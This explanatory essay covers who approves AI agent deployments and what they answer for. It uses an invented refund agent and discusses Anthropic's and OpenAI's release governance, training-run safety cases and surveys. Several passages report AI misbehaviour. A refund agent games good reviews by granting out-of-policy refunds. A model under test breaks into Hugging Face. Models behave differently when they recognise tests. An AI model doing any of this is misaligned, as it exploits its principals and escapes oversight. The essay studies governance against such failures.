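# Who approves the deployment of an AI agent, and what the approver answers for

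## What a deployment sign-off is and what can be attached to it

A deployment sign-off is a recorded decision by an authorised person or body that an AI agent may be deployed, meaning put to real use inside the organisation or with customers and the public. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, accounts or other software, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text. The record can be a signed form, a committee's minutes or an email giving approval. Most of the difficulty lies in working out what the approval covered and what the approver stands to lose if it was a mistake.

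An online retailer, invented for this example, has a long queue of complaints. Its head of customer service proposes an agent that will read a customer's message, look up the order, decide whether the refund policy applies, and send the money back if it does. If this agent misreads the policy, it can pay a refund that isn't owed, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. A customer who notices the mistake can then exploit it again.

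IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, divides an agent into a language model that does the planning, written instructions, memory, tools for acting on other systems, protocols that connect them, controls, and logs. It also separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it can decide for itself how to reach the goal). The retailer could give its agent full access to the payment system but make it follow a script line by line, or give it very little access but let it choose its own steps. A form reading "refund agent: approved" would not show which of these the approver meant to approve.

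Between the proposal and the day someone switches the agent off, the retailer has at least seven things it could ask somebody to sign:

1. The purpose: settling claims for late and damaged orders, and leaving warranty disputes to people.
2. The underlying model, including its supplier and version.
3. The data and tools the agent may reach. Reading order histories is fairly harmless. Writing to the payment system isn't.
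4. The spending limits, say $100 per refund and $5,000 a day in total. The retailer needs the daily figure too, because a thousand plausible $40 refunds come to $40,000.
5. The launch, perhaps to a small share of customers at first.
6. Each later change to any of the above.
7. Retirement: who switches the agent off, and who cancels its access to the payment system.

The retailer could collect one signature for the whole list, or seven from seven people, but then nobody may have looked at the list as a whole. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for approving agents one use case at a time, addresses this by bundling most of the list into an "Agent Operating Envelope". The envelope sets out what the agent may and may not do, with which accounts, tools and counterparties, up to what limits, for how long, and when it must hand over to a person or lose its access. The approver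 decides on the envelope as a whole, including the combined effect of many small actions.

Even a well-defined envelope leaves out the decisions that led to it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions. They want the record to include the earlier ones that made it inevitable, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. At the retailer, an analyst might have dismissed a dozen unusual refunds as noise during the pilot, and the approver would sign without ever hearing about them.

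Retirement is easy to forget when proposing an AI agent, but companies sometimes shut agents down. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders in which 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. Sinch, a communications vendor, commissioned the survey, so the exact figure may be unreliable.

### Approving the agent and approving a refund

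Suppose the retailer lets the agent pay refunds up to $100 by itself and sends anything larger to a support worker, who clicks yes or no. That click is per-action approval, which is a human's consent to one step before the agent takes it. The worker may never have seen a test result, and did not approve the agent or choose the $100 threshold. Whoever signed off the deployment made those decisions, and also decided to rely on the worker as the safeguard for large refunds.

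Cuneo and colleagues grade these arrangements on a five-level scale. At level 0 the agent only retrieves and presents information, and at level 1 it recommends while a human acts. At level 2 it acts, but each consequential action needs explicit human approval. At level 3 it carries out a defined class of actions without asking, and at level 4 it coordinates broader tasks under supervision. The scale classifies each action separately, so the refund agent is at level 3 below $100 and at level 2 above it.

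Per-action approval has its own problems. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and it warns about automation bias, the tendency to go along with what a machine proposes. It recommends monitoring how often humans overrule the agent and how fast they respond. A support worker who approves 400 refunds in a shift, spending four seconds on each, creates a record of consent but provides little oversight. The scope of each approval also matters. In Cuneo and colleagues' invented example of a banking assistant, the client's approval covers only one payee, amount, currency and date, and changing any of these requires a new approval.

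Reviewers are a separate group who examine evidence and advise. At the retailer, a security engineer tries to trick the agent into paying out, a lawyer checks consumer law, and someone in finance estimates the losses. The approver is the person who must say yes before the agent can launch. A reviewer may hold a veto, which lets them stop the launch alone but not authorize it.

US federal agencies already split the roles this way for their computer systems. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* describes an official who can "formally assume responsibility" for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. The federal security control in CSF Tools' *CA-6* requires that official to authorise the system before it starts operating. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists a separate role for independently assessing the system's safeguards.

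### Why one signature does not last

Small changes after a sign-off can leave a company running an agent that nobody approved. The head of customer service signs off on an agent in September. The supplier updates the model in October, someone edits the agent's instructions in November to make it sound more generous, and an engineer adds a tool for issuing store credit in December. By February, the head of customer service works somewhere else.

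The current version of IMDA's framework adds recommendations on managing changes because small changes can have outsized effects, more so as systems grow more complex. Cuneo and colleagues would reopen the assessment whenever the agent's behaviour, cost, data, model, tools, scale or authority changes. They would let staff narrow or suspend the agent as a protective step, but would require a new decision for any expansion. At the retailer, an engineer on night duty could cut the refund limit to zero, but nobody could raise it to $500 without going back to the approver. This rule seems right to me, and it needs stating because most permission systems make both changes equally easy.

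Some changes that affect a deployed agent come from outside the business. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes a rule that, from 1 January 2027, requires businesses to try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back. A retailer that launched its agent lawfully in September could be breaking the law in January without having changed the agent.

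An agent's behaviour can also drift even when nobody edits anything. Future Humanism retells a case, attributed to IBM, in which a customer talked a service agent into an improper refund and then left a good public review. The agent, which its makers had trained to value good reviews, began granting more refunds outside the policy. The account is second-hand, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. A reviewer who checked only the refund policy and spending limits would have missed it.

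An agent goes on carrying out its instruction after the owner whose purpose it served has left. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, "The agent stores the instruction, not the purpose." They propose a register that gives every agent a named owner and an expiry date. Cuneo and colleagues note that an absence of incidents, such as a year without complaints, is informative only if the organisation's monitoring could have revealed a failure.

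### Three conditions for saying yes

Cuneo and colleagues set three conditions for deployment: evidence that the technology can do the job within its limits; permission under law, contract and the organisation's own policy; and an accountable decision to accept the residual risk (the risk that remains after the safeguards). They add that "none of these conditions establishes the others". The refund agent illustrates this.

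The agent might pass every test even though the retailer's contract with its payment processor forbids refunds that no employee has initiated. Or the lawyers might find no obstacle, but nobody has checked whether the daily limit still holds when the agent handles two hundred conversations at once. Or the agent might pass both the tests and the legal review, but finance expects $3,000 a month in wrongful refunds and no one with a budget has agreed to cover that loss. In that last case the agent may well launch anyway, because nothing appears to prevent it.

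A senior signature is the condition most easily mistaken for the other two. A director who signs accepts a risk, but the signature doesn't make the spending limit work any better or change what the processor's contract forbids.

The banking example includes a decision of this kind. The bank's existing payment services are sound, but their connection to the new assistant is "not yet demonstrated", and several of the tests and controls it needs do not exist yet. The bank therefore authorises engineering and evaluation but withholds deployment. Cuneo and colleagues say they have not validated their method empirically, so it is unknown whether companies that follow it launch better agents. The three conditions are independent whether or not the method works, because of what each one requires.

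### What the approver answers for

Now suppose the daily limit fails, and over one weekend the agent pays $60,000 to people who have found wording that triggers a payment.

Authority is the right to approve the deployment. The retailer's organisation chart gives it to the head of customer service, but in practice it may belong to the engineer who controls the agent's access to the payment system and can switch the agent on without asking. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes a score for the gap between authority on paper and authority in practice, though nobody has tested it.

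On Monday the head of customer service has to explain what the tests covered, who raised concerns and why the launch went ahead. This duty to explain and justify is called answerability, and it is one part of accountability. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* presents the same elements as steps, starting with answerability and ending with consequences. If the retailer's board hears the explanation but has no power to do anything more, the process stops at answerability.

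Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a signed record is not enough unless it can have consequences: "If the record can change nothing, the name is decoration." These consequences need not be punishments; they also include correction and institutional change. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want reviews to judge the decision rather than its outcome, so that an approver can use the record to defend a reasonable approval that turned out badly. An approver who goes through such a review and keeps the job has still been accountable, since dismissal was possible.

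Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it may fall on the company, on a person or on both. A tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's false statements, according to the trade site CMSWire. Liability can occur separately from everything described above. For example, the retailer may owe customers money over a decision that no employee has to explain, and an approver may lose their job over a failure that broke no law.

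### Many hands

By the time the $60,000 is gone, many people have been involved with the refund agent. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson argued that individuals can still fairly be held responsible, and that blaming the person at the top or everyone collectively distorts responsibility. He defended judging individuals by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

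Much of the work of assigning responsibility is then rejecting excuses. Thompson (2017) observes in *Designing Responsibility* that if one person is excused because someone else would have done the same thing, each of the others can be excused too, which leaves no one responsible. Ignorance fails as an excuse when a competent official should have expected that kind of mistake. The head of customer service should have foreseen that customers would try to fool the agent, even if not the exact words that succeeded. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. For example, there may be no one who is responsible for the refund losses as a whole, but one or two people are probably responsible for the failure to test the daily limit under load.

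AI systems make the tracing harder. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies an older formulation of the problem to machine learning: the most visible cause of a mishap often lies somewhere other than where people made the decision. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, describe a case in which each of an agent's skills passes its own safety review and the combination still breaks the rules. Each party then points to another. They propose to measure a party's causal contribution, κ, by subtraction:

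κ = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, with that party's decisions taken out)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the refund agent had a 30% chance of a costly run of bad refunds. Without the product manager's decision to reward good reviews, the chance would have been 5%, so the manager's κ is 0.25. Without the engineer's decision to raise the limit, it would have been 20%, so the engineer's κ is 0.10. Hu and colleagues make responsibility proportional to κ, but only for harms the party could reasonably have foreseen, and they assign the rest to institutions that could have closed the gap but did not. They treat κ as a theoretical reference point, to be approximated from logs and replays.

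The subtraction fails in a familiar case, where either of two directors could have launched the agent alone and both said yes. Removing one yes changes nothing, so κ is zero for each director, which lets each of them use the excuse that someone else would have approved it. Thompson's solution, borrowed from legal theory, is to count an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient action been present. Under this test, both directors' approvals count as causes.

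Scholars disagree about how much responsibility remains unassigned after all this. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that some is missing. Thompson holds that in large disasters the harm still exceeds the sum of what individuals did wrong. He proposes appointing named overseers in advance, with a duty to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect that duty. The overseers must be independent and must also know the organisation well, and he admits that these requirements conflict, because inside knowledge tends to come from colleagues one depends on. A retailer choosing someone to sign for its refund agent has the same problem on a small scale, because the person who understands the agent best is probably the one who wants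 to launch it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on who signs in practice and what consequences they face. AI developers' written rules show who is supposed to approve a release, while surveys and incident accounts give a rough idea of who does so in the companies that use agents. Law and enforcement records show who has been held responsible. Case histories and experiments bear on how deadlines and incentives affect reviewers. The records of licensed engineers, medical-device makers and software teams are also relevant, because these groups were signing off on work long before AI agents existed.

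## Written rules: who approves releases at AI developers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model's risks are acceptable. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects some of Anthropic's directors. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a designee decides after hearing from an advisory group. OpenAI has said it is rewriting the framework.

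| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the risk | In-house experts | Evaluation staff (the framework names no team) |
| Advises | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee |
| Can overrule | Board and Trust, by withholding an approval that only some cases need | Board, by reversing the decision |
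| Hears afterwards | Board, Trust and staff; the public gets a redacted report | Board committee; staff who ask; the public, for major deployments |

Both documents cover only the worst outcomes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. A refund agent that gives away $60,000 over a weekend falls far below either threshold, even if it runs on one of these companies' models. The developer's approval of a model does not cover the agents that run on it, so the retailer still needs its own approver.

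### Anthropic: two approvers and a report

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has in use. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues review it for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. They then send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the Board and the Trust. Directors who saw only the finished report wouldn't know whether anyone had objected.

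The Risk Report must state the residual risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. This is close to the accountable decision that Cuneo and colleagues require, but it doesn't correspond to individual releases, because each report covers whatever is in use on a given date and new models come out between reports. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis, but it doesn't promise to publish the approval itself.

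The Responsible Scaling Officer's six listed duties are to approve development and deployment decisions based on the risk assessments, review major contracts, propose changes to the policy, oversee its implementation and resources, handle reports of noncompliance, and make judgement calls on what the policy means. The officer and the chief executive must both agree to a release, so either could presumably stop one even if the other wanted it. But Anthropic never describes this as a veto, and its procedures have no rule for resolving a disagreement.

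The officer also interprets the rules, applies them, and receives complaints about both. Anthropic therefore lets staff choose who receives a complaint, and the choices include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, one of the choices must be a Board member. Staff can report anonymously, and Anthropic commits to investigate promptly, correct any problems it confirms, and protect the person who reported them from retaliation. The Board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not. Anthropic must promptly tell the Board about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk, but it does not have to tell the public. A revised reporting policy that Anthropic (2026) posted in March also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

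#### When the argument is that competitors are just as dangerous

The two approvers do not make the decision when the case for release relies on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. This is the argument that a company's systems add relatively little risk given the risks that other AI systems already impose. Suppose Anthropic found that a new model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and three competitors already sold equally capable models with weaker safeguards. The absolute risk would be high, but Anthropic could argue that its own release added little risk.

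If that argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. The extra scrutiny makes sense because every developer can point to the others at the same time. Thompson's objection to excusing one person because someone else would have done the same therefore applies to companies too.

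The trigger depends on a judgement about whether the comparison played a "major role" or only a supporting one. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to apply the policy, so the officer may end up deciding whether the Board gets a vote.

This arrangement dates from version 3.0, in February 2026. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic committed to bring its models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now separates the measures it plans to take alone from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. That may well be true, but the change affects the approvers' job. They used to check a model against a standard the company had promised to meet. Now much more depends on how they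 weigh risks against benefits, and it is harder to show afterwards that they weighed them wrongly.

The rules also change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its rules between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anyone judging an old approval would need to know which version was in force on the day it was given.

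### OpenAI: one decider and an advisory group

OpenAI's process starts with automated tests with pass marks set in advance. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement, and it can ask for deeper tests if it isn't sure. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

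A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. Staff therefore write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each one, how well it works, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones.

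The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes the go or no-go decision and accepts the residual risk. The definition is clear because it leaves one person to question afterwards, but the public may not know that person's name and position.

The advisory group has little independence from the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who has the final word within the group. Leadership can also make decisions without the group. OpenAI spells this out so that the group cannot "filibuster". That worry is reasonable, since a committee with no deadline can block a launch by never finishing, but a deadline would have solved the problem without letting leadership skip the advice.

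OpenAI's board has a stronger power on paper than Anthropic's. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board uses this power after leadership has decided, so its effect depends on whether the release can be undone. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people have copies and a reversal achieves very little.

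When the case for a release rests on what competitors are doing, Anthropic brings in more approvers, while OpenAI sets conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must also judge that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI's approach is more specific, but the same leadership that wants to release the model decides whether the company has met the conditions.

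OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive information, so they could find out whether leadership followed the advice. The public probably couldn't, because OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments but not the recommendation.

#### Responsibility without a person

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The newer one's threshold for harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

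Its section on responsibility names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice, with the Irish company's board overseeing the risk. This identifies which company a regulator might contact or fine, but not which person has to explain why the test results looked good enough. Only the older framework helps with that, and OpenAI refers readers to it for details of who decides on a deployment.

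The May framework does improve the written record. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and, more unusually, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. An approver's successor can use such a list to tell when to reopen the question, but nobody wrote one for the retailer's refund agent.

### The disputed team and the unfinished rewrite

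The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Goryachev (2026), retelling the newspaper's account on a personal blog, says the team tested whether OpenAI's models could aid a biological or cyber attack, and that senior staff in separate teams now do that testing. The newspaper and OpenAI could both be partly right if they mean different things by "team", but the public evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

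Disbanding the team wouldn't necessarily have broken any rule. The Preparedness Framework sets out what the Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report must contain, but doesn't assign them to a particular team. That leaves OpenAI free to reorganise, but outsiders can't use the framework to check whether the people producing the evidence have enough staff or a manager who will back them up.

According to the newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, OpenAI merged safety and research that summer under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. If that's right, the people who examine a model and the people who build it share a boss two levels below the approver. This can help safety staff hear about problems earlier, but it can also mean that disagreements get settled before the approver learns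 of them.

On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), it did so because it had concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and because another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, under the existing framework. It does not appear to have published a finished replacement since.

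The old rules, version 2 of the framework, were hard to apply to Astra. They require OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and at the time of writing OpenAI had not specified any. So the company had to write the standard at roughly the same time as it judged whether Astra met it. Under these rules, the chief executive or a designee makes the final judgement.

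The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different gap. The model that escaped was still in testing and no one had yet had to decide whether to release it, so even a very strict approver at the release stage would have come too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

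### Vetoes over training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, put an approval much earlier, during training. OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational and admits that it will be hard to reach.

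The fullest account of the approval process is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The safety case has to cover three things:

- **Alignment training**, meaning the steps that make bad behaviour less likely to develop. Staff repair flawed tasks that a model could exploit for a high score, and track whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.
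- **Containment**, meaning the isolated environment the model runs in and the infrastructure around it. Testers keep attacking both to find weaknesses.
- **Live monitoring**, with a time limit for responding to priority alerts. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

Once the safety case is ready, a colleague who didn't write it looks for holes in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. This addresses a weakness in most review processes, where the people who want a project to go ahead also write the document that defends it. Under these rules, a senior leader sees at least one attempt to prove the safety case wrong, though how serious that attempt is depends on who picks the dissenter and how much time they get.

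The case then goes to three senior leaders, any of whom can veto the run: the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. Suppose each has a 30% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three rely on the same briefing and miss the same things, the chance falls towards 30%. Separate vetoes also block more sound runs. If each leader wrongly blocks 5% of sound runs, three independent leaders will block about 14%.

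The numbers are invented, but they show why the reporting lines matter. If research and safety still answered to the same vice president in September, two of the three vetoes might not be very independent. OpenAI could have reduced this problem by giving a veto to someone outside management. The Safety and Security Committee can read the safety case, and auditors must have enough access to check it, but neither has a veto in the published accounts.

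Under OpenAI's guidelines, the leaders responsible for a training run also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. The rule covers the head and vice president of research, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a short Chinese news report. The effect on reviews is the only personal consequence for a decision-maker in any of these documents. It is also vague, because a review weighs many things and OpenAI hasn't said how much a poor safety case would matter if the model succeeded.

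A run can also be stopped without a veto. 卜 reports that if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must immediately activate a plan for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers have to look for the cause by experiment, for example by removing one element of the training and seeing whether the bad behaviour still appears. Employees can ask to see the original records, and OpenAI is to publish its conclusions once the investigation ends. An approver who let a bad run through could then face questions from colleagues who had read those records.

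These guidelines apply to training, and OpenAI says it is still putting them into practice. Under the Preparedness Framework, nobody below the chief executive or designee can veto a release. On paper, OpenAI's head of safety can stop a training run alone but can only advise against releasing the resulting model. One could defend the difference, since a dangerous model may do damage before anyone releases it, as the Hugging Face case showed. Still, a head of safety with doubts has good reason to raise them during training, while they still have the power to block.

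### Models that only employees use

An internal deployment can be risky too. An AI agent that writes code at an AI company may have access to research systems and unreleased models, and could affect how the company trains and tests its next model. An internal deployment can also begin more easily without a formal decision, because no customer is waiting for an announcement.

Anthropic gives the Responsible Scaling Officer authority over deployment decisions without limiting it to public releases. However, its Risk Reports cover an internal model only if the model poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings or from automating research. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic has 30 days after concluding that a model poses such risks to publish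 an analysis, so employees may have been using the model for weeks before outsiders learn about the risk. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how it decided on internal deployments that began between reports and assess whether those decisions still seem reasonable. This is answerability in the sense of the previous section, although Anthropic assesses its own decisions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they represent a substantial increase in capability. These agents go through the same process as a public release, and the Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. A model with High cybersecurity capability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, which may include human approval of each action. OpenAI suggests testing whether the people who receive warnings reliably understand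 them and act before significant harm occurs. A company could fail this test even if a person approved every action.

The May framework is less definite about internal use. OpenAI writes that a model whose residual risk is within acceptable levels "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the sentence does not name an approver. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separated research, internal deployment and external deployment into stages with different protections, including alignment tests and close monitoring for the internal stage. Separating the stages is useful because it gives the company an obvious moment to ask for a signature before employees start using a model.

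### Outsiders with a desk in the building

Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed scope of work. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

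The announcements give the evaluators rights to inspect and publish, but neither makes a launch depend on their consent. The evaluators could still influence an approver, who might hesitate to sign if a critical report was likely to appear a month later. Comparing them to bank examiners makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because bank examiners have a regulator behind them and the bank can't end their visit.

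External reviewers under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy normally comment after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Anthropic requires an external review when a report covers a model capable enough to automate its AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can request a review in other cases and must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move the external review ahead of the Board's and may later require this, which would be an improvement when the Board has to vote.

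### How often anyone has said no

None of these documents gives the number of refusals or commits the company to publishing it. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because an advisory group that never recommends against a launch might be timid, or it might send weak proposals back before they reach a final vote.

Some refusals become public. In August OpenAI paused Astra work and about two weeks of reinforcement learning, and put its largest training run on hold. On 29 September, IT之家 reported that the company had again paused training of its latest models after agents behaved unexpectedly. The published rules don't show who asked for these pauses, whether anyone senior resisted, or whether the same people would have stopped a finished product with a launch date.

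In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The disclosure shows that Anthropic does some checking of its own compliance, but the lapses it reported were procedural. The yearly outside review it now commissions also covers only whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, not whether its decisions were good.

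Release decisions are getting harder to judge, even for insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two honest approvers could read the same evidence and disagree, so it matters a lot whether the testers feel free to say what worries them.

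David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit and argued in an essay in October that the company's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson blames the culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

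The other account is *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. It is addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. They write that they kept to the working norms of the time, and that colleagues are now "left guessing where the line is". They acknowledge that other versions of the events are circulating, and their letter gives only one side of an employment dispute. But safety cases depend on someone being willing to write the dissent, and Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme.

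## Surveys and incident accounts: who approves agents in the companies that use them

Companies that use agents rarely publish their approval rules the way Anthropic and OpenAI do. Outsiders learn who approves agents at a bank or a retailer mostly from surveys, many of which security vendors pay for, and from press accounts of incidents.

### Who the surveys name

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. It asked who would have ultimate responsibility for AI in their organisation. AI here includes chatbots and forecasting tools as well as agents.

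*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals about agents in particular, conducted for the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance. Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Two of the questions were which team is primarily responsible for deciding how agents log in to systems and what they can reach, and who is responsible when an agent does something unintended or undesired.

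| | ISACA: ultimately responsible for AI | Baron: decides agents' access | Baron: responsible when an agent goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board or executives | 28% | – | – |
| Security | 13% (its chief) | 28% | 28% (with IT) |
| IT | 18% (technology or information chief) | 19% | (counted above) |
| Development or engineering | – | 21% | 25% |
| Identity and access team | – | 9% | – |
| Business or product owner | – | – | 18% |
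| The user who started the task | – | – | 6% |
| Several teams together | – | – | 9% |
| No clear owner | – | 9% | – |
| Don't know | 20% | – | 15% |

A dash means there is no published figure. None of the columns gives the share of companies in which a particular person approves a launch. The column on deciding an agent's access comes closest, but a security team that controls how the refund agent logs in may have no say in whether the retailer should have a refund agent. Legal and privacy staff don't appear in the table, though they probably approve many launches.

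In the last column, respondents named technical teams as responsible about three times as often as business or product owners, which fits poorly with the business owner's role. At the retailer, this would mean that the head of customer service requests and approves the agent, but the engineers answer for the $60,000. But "responsible" could also mean whoever has to fix the problem, and IT and security staff are the ones called to do that. Sales directors might answer the survey quite differently.

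The sample is also small. Even if Baron had drawn 228 companies at random, a gap like 28% to 21% could easily be due to chance. And 18% of respondents said their organisation used no agents, while only 15% said it had none in production, so some respondents must have misread a question.

Figures on committees are even less precise. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compiles results from three separate studies. In one, 40% of organisations had board or committee oversight of AI. In another, 53% had a formal approval process for AI, and 83% had an AI steering committee or intended to set one up, so the 83% includes some that had no committee.

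### The figures about agents that nobody approved

*Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, reports that 82% of organisations have found agents running that nobody had approved. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and co-wrote the questionnaire. Rosenbacke and colleagues repeat the figure in those words but warn that it is rough.

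The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), though, describes the agents in its announcement as "previously unknown". A marketing director may have approved such an agent in writing without telling the security department, and an agent on that department's list may have no approver. The figure also counts a company that found one unknown agent the same as a company that found fifty, although half of the 82% said it had happened more than once. It is decent evidence that many companies lack a complete list of their agents, which would make it hard for them to know who approved each one.

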